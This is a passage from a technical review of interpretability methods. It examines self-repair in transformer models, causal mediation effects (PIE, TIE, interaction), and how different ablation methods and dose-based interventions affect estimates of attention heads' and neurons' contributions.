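To see what triggers each response, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads but left it in place for every other component. The suppressing heads raised their contribution, so they respond to the retrieval signal directly. The backup heads responded only to the full ablation, which suggests that they depend on a wider change in the computation. Cutting only the connection between a retrieval head and its backup would therefore not reveal the backup relationship.

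### Other models and other kinds of damage

Gupta and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis in OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share of the deficit left after release grew with model size across four models. In the largest, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the remaining loss slightly exceeded the original deficit, so the suppressing heads were adding to the loss. This supports the result for release but not necessarily for total repair, since the smallest and largest OPT models both showed substantial repair when the researchers removed more heads. The same three channels accounted for the repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but testing one model is not enough to identify an effect of size.

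The experiments also included quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits weakens these heads without switching them off. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B, and from 0.41 to 0.98 between the smallest and largest OPT models. So the effect of size does not depend on setting outputs to zero. The amount of repair seems to depend on the kind of damage, because Pythia-410M restored the whole deficit after ablation but less than half of it after quantization.

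Pruning gave less consistent results. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads at once, which can also remove heads that would have compensated. Repair declined with model size when pruning removed many of the top retrieval heads, but random pruning showed no clear trend.

Newer models also contain components that oppose the answer. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. Of 81 downstream neurons and similar units, 52 worked against those neurons. This proportion may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers picked units that write words related to truth and falsehood. The proportion also doesn't show how much of a loss these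 units restore.

Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. The opposition grows roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output. This does not contradict the decline in suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured, since two layers can oppose each other in directions unrelated to the answer.

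The evidence for backup heads in newer models is weaker. *Conditional Co-Ablation* applied its method to induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The heads it selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

None of these studies measures repair across several sizes of a recent model family, and the largest model in any of them is Pythia-12B. The full accounting covers only templated IOI sentences and relies mostly on zero ablation, which tends to change the length of the residual stream more than other replacements do. It would be risky to assume that a much larger current model repairs little.

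### What each channel means for mediation

The accounting sorts responses by component, but their meaning for mediation depends on what each component was doing before the ablation. There are three cases:

| Channel | Intact model | After the ablation | What a small drop implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of standing opposition | A later component cancels part of what the head writes | It cancels less | The head's net effect was already small |
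| Recruitment | A backup contributes little | It contributes more | The head contributed more than the drop suggests |
| Rescaling | One factor scales the whole stream | The factor changes | The drop partly reflects the length of the stream |

When the ablation is the treatment, all three are part of the indirect effect. They matter differently when the prompt is the treatment and the ablated head is the mediator. In the earlier pair of invented networks, noising a head that wrote 0.5 logits gave an indirect effect of 0.2 with either a counterweight or a backup. With the counterweight, 0.2 accurately measures the head's net effect in the intact model.

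With the backup, the full 0.5 reaches the intact output, and the ablation compares the head with its backup instead of with its absence. This comparison helps predict whether the model can work without the head, but it understates the head's contribution.

A researcher cannot isolate rescaling by holding one component at its clean output, because a single factor multiplies every contribution. The share of the repair credited to rescaling also depends partly on convention. Gupta and colleagues measure all contributions with the clean factor and assign the rest to N. If they used the factor from the damaged run instead, some of N would move into the other terms. Freezing the factor prevents repair through rescaling, but the result then describes a network that normalizes differently from the real one.

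Some heads do not fit a single row of the table. Head 10.7 goes from suppressing the correct name to promoting it, so its response begins as release and ends as recruitment. The documented backup heads already contribute 0.57 logits while the name movers are intact. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the IOI heads whose responses they could fit are all counterweights, including some that others call backups.

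## The no-interaction assumption

The pure and total indirect effects of a component differ by the mediated interaction, INT, so they are equal only if INT is zero. The same condition arises in epidemiology, where Robins and Greenland showed that a trial can separate direct from indirect effects if it randomizes both the treatment and an intervention that blocks the mediator, provided that treatment and mediator never interact to cause the disease. If they do interact, the trial can't separate the two effects, but it can still estimate the portion eliminated, which is how much of the disease caused by the treatment would disappear if doctors controlled the mediator.

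### What the assumption requires

The assumption concerns each person separately, and van der Laan and Petersen (2004), in *Estimation of Direct and Indirect Causal Effects in Longitudinal Studies*, give it a form that translates into the symbols used here as:

Y(a, m) - Y(a', m) = B, for every m

B is the treatment's direct effect on one person. It may vary between people, but for each person it must be the same whatever value the mediator is fixed at. Van der Laan and Petersen give the example of HIV treatment, where the mediator is the amount of virus in the blood and the outcome is the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Some drugs may protect these cells directly by preventing them from self-destructing. If more virus makes more cells self-destruct, the drug's direct effect is larger when a patient has more virus, and the assumption fails.

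Part of the assumption is testable. It implies that the average effects of treatment and mediator add up, so researchers can randomize both and test for an interaction between the averages. Finding none does not establish the assumption for individuals. Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, sort people by how they would respond to each combination of treatment and mediator, and some of these types can cancel each other out. Suppose that half of the patients in the invented drug trial recover if they have either the drug or an active enzyme, while the other half need both. The drug then cures only the first half when the enzyme is inactive and only the second half when it is active. The average direct effect is 50 percentage points either way, even though the direct effect depends on the enzyme in every patient.

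Many estimates don't need the no-interaction assumption. Van der Laan and Petersen describe an exercise programme that reduces heart disease partly by encouraging people to stop smoking. The effect of exercise if nobody smoked is a controlled direct effect, and researchers can estimate it whether or not exercise and smoking interact. They need the assumption when they subtract this effect from the total effect and call the remainder the indirect effect. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation when there is interaction. That seems too strong, since the remainder is still the portion of the total effect that would be eliminated if nobody smoked.

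In studies of people, any one of three assumptions justifies the same formula for natural effects. The first is that treatment and mediator do not interact. The second is cross-world independence, which allows them to interact. Van der Laan and Petersen add a third, that among people with the same measured characteristics, the direct effect at a fixed mediator value does not depend on the value the mediator would have had without treatment. They argue that this third assumption is usually more plausible.

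| Estimate | Does it need the no-interaction assumption? |
|---|---|
| Total effect | No |
| CDE(m) for a stated m | No |
| TE - CDE(m), read as an indirect effect | Yes |
| Natural effects inferred from data on people | Yes, unless one of the two independence assumptions holds |
| PIE or TIE from paired patching | No |
| PIE used in place of TIE, or PDE + PIE read as the total effect | Only for the two mediator values that the prompts produce |

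In a transformer, the prompt can affect the output only through activations, so an interaction between the prompt and a head is an interaction between the head and other activations. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* covers the corresponding case in a regression model, where the treatment also changes a variable L that affects both the mediator and the outcome. The no-interaction assumption then rules out any product of the mediator with either the treatment or L in the model for the outcome. For an attention head, L includes the rest of the residual stream, so the assumption excludes every later computation in which the head's effect depends on the rest of the stream. Attention, MLPs and normalization all work this way, so the assumption is almost never exactly true of a trained transformer, and what matters in practice is the size of the error.

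### Two networks with the same ablation score

Consider a head that contributes c logits directly to the right answer, with c = 3 on the clean prompt and c = 0 on the baseline prompt. Let t stand for everything else that differs between the prompts, with t = 1 on the clean prompt and t = 0 on the baseline. Here are two invented networks that contain this head:

Steady counterweight: Y = c - 0.5c

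Backup: Y = c + max(0, 1.5t - c)

The counterweight always writes minus half of what the head writes. The backup writes nothing as long as the head supplies at least 1.5 logits. If the head supplies less than that on the clean prompt, the backup makes up the shortfall.

| Network | Baseline run, Y(a') | Noised run, Y(a, M(a')) | Denoised run, Y(a', M(a)) | Clean run, Y(a) | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
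| Steady counterweight | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | -1.5 |

With the ablation as the treatment, both networks have a direct effect of -3, a total effect of -1.5 and self-repair of 1.5, so they differ only in the other runs.

The network with the counterweight satisfies the no-interaction assumption. Its formula does not contain t, so changing the prompt while holding c fixed has no effect at any value of c. The network with the backup violates the assumption because the direct effect depends on the mediator. Changing the prompt adds 1.5 logits if c is held at 0, 0.5 if c is held at 1, and nothing if c is held at 3.

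The erasure and self-repair toy networks of McGrath and colleagues are extreme versions of this pair. Let their input u be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the baseline. In the erasure network, all four runs give 0, so PIE, TIE and INT are all 0. In the self-repair network, the baseline run gives 0 and the other three give 1, so PIE is 1, TIE is 0 and INT is -1.

McGrath and colleagues did not run the equivalent comparison in their 7-billion-parameter model. They inserted layer outputs from other prompts into the original run, but not the original outputs into runs on the other prompts. Their finding that the network restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers is therefore compatible with either an INT of zero or a strongly negative one.

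### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out how large INT can be for a single component. The residual stream just after the component writes to it is the sum of the component's output and everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ be the function that turns this stream into the outcome, which includes all the later layers. Let δM be the change in the component's output from the baseline prompt to the clean one, δB the change in the bypass, and z' the stream on the baseline prompt. The four runs then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram:

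INT = [Ψ(z' + δM + δB) - Ψ(z' + δB)] - [Ψ(z' + δM) - Ψ(z')]

The first bracket is the TIE and the second is the PIE. INT is therefore the amount by which the effect of moving along δM changes when the stream also moves along δB. For a smooth function, that is a matter of second derivatives:

INT = δMᵀ H δB

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

H is the Hessian of Ψ, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The double bars denote the length of a vector, and the curvature at a point is the largest second derivative, ignoring sign, in any direction. The proof takes five steps:

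1. Define g(s, r) = Ψ(z' + s δM + r δB), with s and r running from 0 to 1.
2. Each bracket is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the integral of ∂g/∂s over s, with r = 1 for the TIE and r = 0 for the PIE.
3. The difference between these integrals is the change in ∂g/∂s as r goes from 0 to 1, integrated over s. INT is therefore the double integral of ∂²g/∂r∂s.
4. By the chain rule, this second derivative is δMᵀ∇²Ψ δB. The two δ vectors are constant, so they come out of the integral and leave the averaged Hessian between them.
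5. At every point, the integrand is at most the product of the two lengths and the largest curvature, so its average is too.

The identity requires Ψ to be twice continuously differentiable. Softmax, LayerNorm and the usual smooth activation functions satisfy this, but ReLU and the invented backup do not, because max has a kink. INT is still well defined in those cases, and the four runs still measure it.

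In a variant of the counterweight example, the counterweight operates only on the clean prompt, so Y = c - 0.5ct. The mixed second derivative with respect to c and t is -0.5. Since c changes by 3 and t by 1, the formula gives INT = -0.5 × 3 × 1 = -1.5. The PIE is 3 and the TIE is 1.5. The backup example has the same values, although nothing in this network takes over from the head. The two networks differ on the clean run, which gives 1.5 logits here and 3 with the backup.

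Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for INT to be zero. The first is that changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. The second is that the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add up over the parallelogram, which is always true if the later layers are affine there (linear plus a constant). The effects can add up without being linear. Even if the later layers' response to the component is sharply curved, INT is zero as long as the curve is the same on both prompts. INT can also be zero by coincidence, if positive and negative curvature cancel.

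### Measurements in real and compiled models

To see how much interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of a model twice, by average TIE and by average PIE, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that interaction leaves the order unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the result depends heavily on the task and the baseline prompt:

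| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapped names | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word changes the gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | Different names replace all the originals | 0.509 |

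In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. On this task and on IOI with unrelated names, the rankings agreed even less in larger models. The correlation was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task.

A rank correlation is a crude measure of interaction. It gives every head the same weight, including the many that do almost nothing, and very small interactions can reorder those. An interaction that halved every head's effect, on the other hand, would not change the ranking at all. The values for individual heads are more informative. These are average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names as the baseline:

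| Group | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | -0.47 to 0.38 | -2.28 to -0.44 |
| Backup name movers | -0.36 to 0.48 | -0.36 to 0.34 | -0.37 to 0.18 |
| Negative name movers | -1.61 to -0.85 | -1.25 to -0.83 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| S-inhibition | -0.02 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 1.21 | 0.38 to 1.24 |
| Induction | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.08 | 0.11 to 1.06 |
| Duplicate-token | -0.14 to 0.00 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
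| Previous-token | -0.01 to 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.07 to 0.45 |

Name mover 9.9 has the largest PIE of all 144 heads, at 2.575. Its INT of -2.281 cancels most of this and leaves a TIE of 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Name mover 9.6 has the second-largest PIE, at 1.085, but its TIE of -0.473 is the third lowest. Judged by noising alone, this head would appear to harm the model's performance.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern, with almost no PIE and a clearly positive INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the baseline prompt has no repeated name for these heads to detect. The outcome measure probably contributes too, because the baseline prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal about which position to avoid can do little to make the model favor one name over the other. The induction heads matter only if the right names are available to the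 name movers. This is interaction without compensation, because the heads in the chain depend on one another instead of replacing one another.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the name movers' pattern, a positive PIE with a negative INT, "backup compensation", but a counterweight that operates only on the clean prompt could also contribute to it. McDougall and colleagues found that negative name mover 10.7 suppresses a predicted word by attending back to its earlier occurrence in the text. When a researcher inserts the clean output of 9.9 into a baseline run, "Mary" has no earlier occurrence, so 10.7 probably cannot suppress it in the usual way. Some of the gap between 2.58 and 0.29 may therefore come from suppression that is missing on the baseline prompt, rather than from backups that become active on the clean one. Measuring the direct contributions of later heads in the intact clean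 run would help separate the two, because a counterweight, unlike an idle backup, already writes against the answer in that run.

The results for the backup heads are further evidence that a negative INT is not a reliable sign that a head is a backup. Four of these heads behave like ordinary name movers, and all four have a negative INT. For three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), ablating the head has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working.

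The size of the interaction also depends on a head's position in the network. The three circuit heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small (11.2, 11.9 and 11.10) have INT values of only 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021. Only one MLP and the final normalization come after them, so little computation remains in which their output could interact with the rest of the residual stream.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also varied the distance in their bound by moving the inserted output of six heads gradually from its clean value to its baseline value. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to that distance. The invented backup would instead produce no interaction until the head had lost half of its output, and then a steady increase. The measured pattern looks more like a gradual response than a switch, but it is an average over many prompts. Backups that switch on at different points on different prompts could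 produce the same pattern.

Interactions are less common in compiled models than in trained ones. Tracr translates a short program directly into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting models to test methods for finding circuits because they already know the correct circuit. Tracr gives every program variable its own separate directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if a later operation combines that variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Of 129 such programs, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component and input. In the other 30, INT was zero for nearly half of the cases in which patching changed the output. Noising and denoising nearly always agree in these models, so testing a method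 on them doesn't show how well it handles the interactions in a trained network.

### Why early work found additive effects

The first mediation study of a language model found almost no interaction for attention heads. Vig and colleagues used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. The mediator was a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. They measured the PDE and the PIE, which add up to the total effect only if INT is zero. For the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, the sum roughly equalled the total, a result they called surprising in a nonlinear model.

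Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* and concluded that gender bias is "decomposable" into direct and indirect effects. They also compared the sum of the heads' separate indirect effects with the effect of changing all the heads together. They found a difference of 0.7% to 11.3% and concluded that the heads work mostly independently.

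Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the additivity to the prompts. Changing one pronoun moves both the head and its bypass only a short distance, so the bound on INT is small. This is plausible, but a one-word difference doesn't guarantee a small change. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1.

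The scale of the outcome probably helped as well. Kaufman and colleagues warn that splitting a total effect by subtraction requires differences, not ratios. Vig and colleagues measured each effect as a proportional change in a ratio of probabilities. Contributions that add in logits multiply in such a ratio, but if the multipliers are close to 1, adding the proportional changes gives nearly the same result. The average total effect for GPT-2 small on these pronoun sentences was 0.249, a rise of about a quarter in the ratio. If a head and the rest of the network contributed equally to that rise and did not interact in logits, each would multiply the ratio by 1.118, and their separate effects would sum to 0.235, close to the full 0.249.

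The same calculation gives a very different answer for the "nurse" example, where the total effect was 92.6. Each half multiplies the ratio by about 9.7, so the separate effects sum to only 17.4. The other 75 would count as interaction, although the contributions are additive in logits. Whether the no-interaction assumption holds therefore depends on the scale, and a result in probabilities does not carry over to logits. In the extended study, Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with other measures, including a plain difference in probabilities, and report that their results hold. With effects this small, we expect most scales to agree.

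These results are compatible with the rank correlation of 0.603 Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for gender bias. The ten heads Vig and colleagues checked had the largest indirect effects, while the correlation covers every head in the model.

### When the assumption is safe

A researcher can reasonably treat the PIE and the TIE as equal when the two prompts are similar and the outcome changes little, as with singular and plural subjects. This is also reasonable for components near the output, where little nonlinear computation remains. Neither condition guarantees that the two effects are equal, but a researcher can test the assumption directly with the four runs for the pair of prompts in use.

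The assumption clearly fails for IOI when the baseline prompt uses unrelated names, and researchers need that baseline to detect the induction heads. It should also fail wherever a component works only together with others that the baseline prompt disables. Prompts that differ enough to expose a whole mechanism will therefore often produce large interactions. The low correlations in GPT-2 medium and XL suggest that the problem is at least as serious in bigger models, although rank correlations alone cannot show how large the interactions are.

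A small INT is good evidence that noising and denoising agree, but it says very little about whether the network compensates. The steady counterweight hides half of the head's contribution with an INT of exactly zero. Even a true backup can do the same. Suppose that the invented backup no longer needs the clean prompt:

Y = c + max(0, 1.5 - c)

This backup writes 1.5 logits on either prompt whenever the head writes nothing. The baseline and noised runs both give 1.5, and the denoised and clean runs both give 3. The PIE and the TIE are both 1.5, so INT is zero even though the head contributes 3 logits directly and the backup replaces half of them. A backup breaks the no-interaction assumption only if its output also depends on information that does not come through the head. Real backup name movers probably depend on such information when the baseline prompt uses unrelated names, because they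 can only copy a name that is in the prompt.

The interaction measured in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the baseline. With unrelated names, the name movers have large negative interactions. With swapped names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that INT shrinks sharply and the two rankings nearly match. The network has the same negative heads and backups in both cases, so a researcher who tried only swapped names could have wrongly concluded that nothing compensates for the name movers.

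Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel in an average, as they do between patients who need either the drug or the enzyme and patients who need both. The published confidence interval for head 9.9 implies that its INT has a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than the average PIE. A mean INT near zero could therefore come from a mix of prompts, some on which a head's effect grows and others on which it shrinks.

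INT also describes only the head whose output the researcher changes, not the heads that respond. Backup head 11.2 has an INT of nearly zero (0.002), even though it lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. This reversal can affect the name movers' INT, because it changes the effect of ablating them, but it doesn't affect the INT of 11.2.

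## Whether an ablation is a well-defined treatment

The size of a head's interaction depends on the value a researcher substitutes for its output. Paired patching specifies that value exactly. Many ablation studies instead report the effect of "removing" a head, but later layers still read the residual stream, so the head's output has to be replaced with some value, even if it is a vector of zeros.

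### Versions of a treatment

Studies of people have the same problem. They assume consistency, meaning that the outcome observed in a person who received a treatment is the outcome that person would have had if assigned it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some supplement or use a bottle. A programme that persuades more mothers to start may change this mix, and therefore infant weights. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that when a treatment has unrecognized versions, one person can have several potential outcomes under what looks like a single treatment.

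According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency allows different versions of a treatment as long as the variation does not meaningfully change the outcome. VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, proposes that an intervention is well defined if each individual has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes, under it. VanderWeele and Hernan (2013), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, also cover treatments that researchers create by coarsening a more detailed variable, and effects for which they fix the distribution of versions in advance.

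"Ablate head 9.9" is a coarsened treatment because it covers every vector a researcher might substitute for the one the head writes. Once the researcher specifies the vector, consistency holds exactly, because the same prompt and vector always produce the same logits. Resample ablation also meets VanderWeele's criterion if the researcher specifies the pool of prompts. Each ablation method therefore has a well-defined effect, but the methods are different treatments, so their results are not competing estimates of "the effect of removing the head".

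### What each method puts in the head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of ablation method matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ablated attention heads and MLPs in several ways and compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's. They also introduced optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to search for the constant that does the least damage on average.

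| Method | Replacement | Does the component ever produce it? | Rank correlation with paired replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Usually not | 0.590 |
| Mean | Its average output on the task | Usually not | 0.825 |
| Resample | Its output on a random prompt | Yes, on that prompt | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | Not necessarily | 0.907 |
| Paired | Its output on a matched prompt with different names | Yes, on the matched prompt | 1 |

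The damage from ablating a component clearly depends on the type of ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

In theory, optimal ablation can never do more damage than zero, mean or resample ablation. All four methods insert values that are independent of the current prompt. The expected damage from a random value is an average over the damage from each possible value, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses.

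Li and Janson point out that a replacement deletes information about the prompt and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed value can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training. The best constant and zero both carry no information about the particular prompt, so they attribute all the extra damage from zero ablation to spoofing. Spoofing enlarges the measured drop while self-repair shrinks it, and these errors can partly cancel to give a plausible ablation score.

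Optimal ablation has a clear meaning. It measures how well the model could do on a task without the prompt-specific information that a component provides. But it doesn't recover a contribution that a backup hides, because the constant that replaces the component's output is chosen to minimise damage, which favours values that let the rest of the network compensate. The constant also depends on the task and the measure of damage, and it can still carry information common to every prompt, such as that a name comes next.

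The other assumption is positivity, which requires every value compared to have some chance of occurring. Researchers can force a head to take any value, so they can measure its effect even without positivity. But if no prompt would produce the resulting state, they may learn little about how the model normally works. Resampled and paired values only partly avoid this problem, because the head does produce them but may never do so alongside the rest of the current residual stream.

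### Activations that no prompt produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching creates activations outside the region a model naturally occupies. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, with one natural activation at the right edge and another at the top. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that exhaustive patching of this kind will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

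They found the same thing in practice with three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it, and swapping learned subspaces. In each case, patched activations were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

An ablation that produces an unnatural activation can still give a valid result, because the unnatural part has no effect on the output if it lies in directions that later layers ignore. The result can mislead when the intervention activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects the output after an intervention. In one of their toy networks, a hidden unit stays at zero on every natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one of the B inputs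 changes the decision to A, as intended, but only because that unit becomes active, which is not how the network identifies class A on natural inputs.

There is no general test for this problem. Grant and colleagues kept patched activations closer to natural ones in a 7-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy, but they note that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no ground truth for checking a proposed test.

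A related dispute concerns subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along only some directions. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can combine a direction that later layers ignore with a dormant one, which affects the output but doesn't vary between prompts. For example, suppose an activation is (x, y), where x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the baseline but affects nothing, and the output equals y, which is 0 on both prompts. Denoising the whole activation has no effect. Denoising only its component along the diagonal changes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the output rises by 0.5. This makes the model seem to use the difference between the prompts along the diagonal, but the output rises only because the patch changes y, which is the same on both prompts.

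Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a reply. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, the disagreement is over how often such constructions arise in practice. In this example, also patching the whole activation would reveal the problem, because the smaller patch has an effect that the larger one lacks. Replacing a head's entire output with its output on another prompt avoids this problem, but the new output and the rest of the stream can still be an unnatural combination.

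A backup head that never acts while the name movers work would be a hidden pathway on IOI prompts. Its response to an ablation would be real, but it would be better evidence of the model's robustness than of how the model normally solves the task. Rushing and Nanda observed that backup heads copy names on more general text, which suggests that the pathway is not hidden on all inputs.

### Ablation as a dose

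Ahmad and colleagues replace the choice between "intact" and "ablated" with a continuous scale. They use pairs of prompts, such as a true statement and the same statement with a false ending, and first identify one or two "core" neurons that carry much of the difference. If a core neuron's activation is a(x) on the current prompt and a(x') on its partner, the dose of any replacement value v is:

m = [a(x) + a(x')] / 2

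Δ = a(x') - a(x)

λ(v) = 2(m - v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a dose of -1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favors neither verdict. Doses above +1 or below -1 put the neuron outside the range spanned by the pair.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 - 0) / (-2) = -2 on the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement. On the false statement, Δ has the opposite sign and the dose is +2, so the same ablation strengthens the existing "false" signal. Replacing the activation with 2, their midpoint, would give a neutral dose on both statements.

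Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but not for every pair. Suppose a pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4. Replacing the 2.6 with an overall mean of 2 is a dose of -5, because the pair's contrast is so small. Ahmad and colleagues observed doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put name mover 9.9 outside the natural range on 8% of IOI pairs, compared with 40% for 9.6. Resample ablation from a balanced pool gives a dose near +1, which changes little, or near -1, which reverses the signal, with roughly equal probability.

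One number can describe an ablation here because the task has two classes. Ahmad and colleagues show that with more classes, the same replacement is a different dose for each downstream unit, depending on which direction the unit reads.

### The nested experiment and its results

The main experiment used instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 478 to 598 pairs of factual statements per model. The outcome was the average logit of several spellings of the correct verdict minus the average for the incorrect one. To measure how a downstream unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

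1. Set the core to dose λ on both prompts. The core's values are then equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides.
2. Record the downstream unit's activation on the partner prompt.
3. Insert that activation into the dosed run on the original prompt. The resulting drop in the outcome is the unit's contribution, E_r(λ).

They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

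The slope γ_r describes the part that follows the core, and own_r is what remains when the core is neutral. The unit is a relay that passes on the core's signal if the slope is positive, and a counterweight if it is negative.

Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and -1, then tested them in new experiments at +0.5 and -0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a unit's range of response. Beyond a dose of -1 the response levels off, so they claim the relationship is linear only within the natural range.

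One neuron in Gemma illustrates the equation. It lowers the correct verdict's margin by about 1.07 logits in the intact model. At a neutral dose, where the core favors neither verdict, its line still gives a reduction of about 0.22. At a dose of -1, the neuron raises the margin by 0.54. A neuron that consistently opposes the core should do this, because the core now favors the wrong verdict and opposing it helps the right one. The change can still look like a switch from opposing the model to supporting it, and Ahmad and colleagues call it recruitment in their tables.

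The same units responded in the pretrained versions, so instruction tuning did not produce the lines. Normalization multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it could not turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one. The 4.5% limit on normalization's share of the response is based on one unit each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the strength of the coupling from the weights, by comparing the direction in which a core neuron writes with the directions that a downstream unit reads. The more a unit's alignment stood out from that of random units in the same layer, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, alignment was about as strongly related to a unit's contribution in the intact model as to its slope, and it doesn't show whether the unit opposes or supports the core. It shows that the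 two are connected in the weights, but it doesn't show that the response is linear.

These units account for only a modest amount of repair. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, they restored 6 to 11% of the margin that the intervention erased, compared with 11 to 27% in the pretrained versions. The results come from a single true/false task and one answer position. Because the researchers selected units by the words each unit writes, the sample would have missed any backup whose words were not recognizably about truth or falsity.

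### The same experiment on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea on components that others had chosen by applying doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of IOI prompts that swap the two names. Ten heads from the published work on IOI are in later layers, where they can respond. Seven of them responded linearly to the dose, and all seven were counterweights.

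The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had by far the steepest slope, at -0.886. Backup head 11.2 had the next steepest, at -0.127. Three more of the eight documented backups (10.2, 10.10 and 11.9) also responded linearly. Two others, 10.1 and 10.6, did not respond measurably, and the last two could not respond because they are in the same layer as the core.

Negative name mover 11.10 had a curved response. Controlling head 10.7 as well made that response nearly straight and almost quadrupled its slope. Head 10.7 had apparently been absorbing much of the change before it reached 11.10. Here too, the response was visible in the weights that form a head's query. This fits copy suppression, in which the name movers' output changes where a later head attends.

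### Is repair a standing opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists before any ablation, and that ablation only weakens it. The evidence for this is good for head 10.7 and the strongest units in the factual task. These components already oppose the core in the intact model, and their opposition weakens with even small reductions in the core's signal, which would not happen if they responded only when the core failed.

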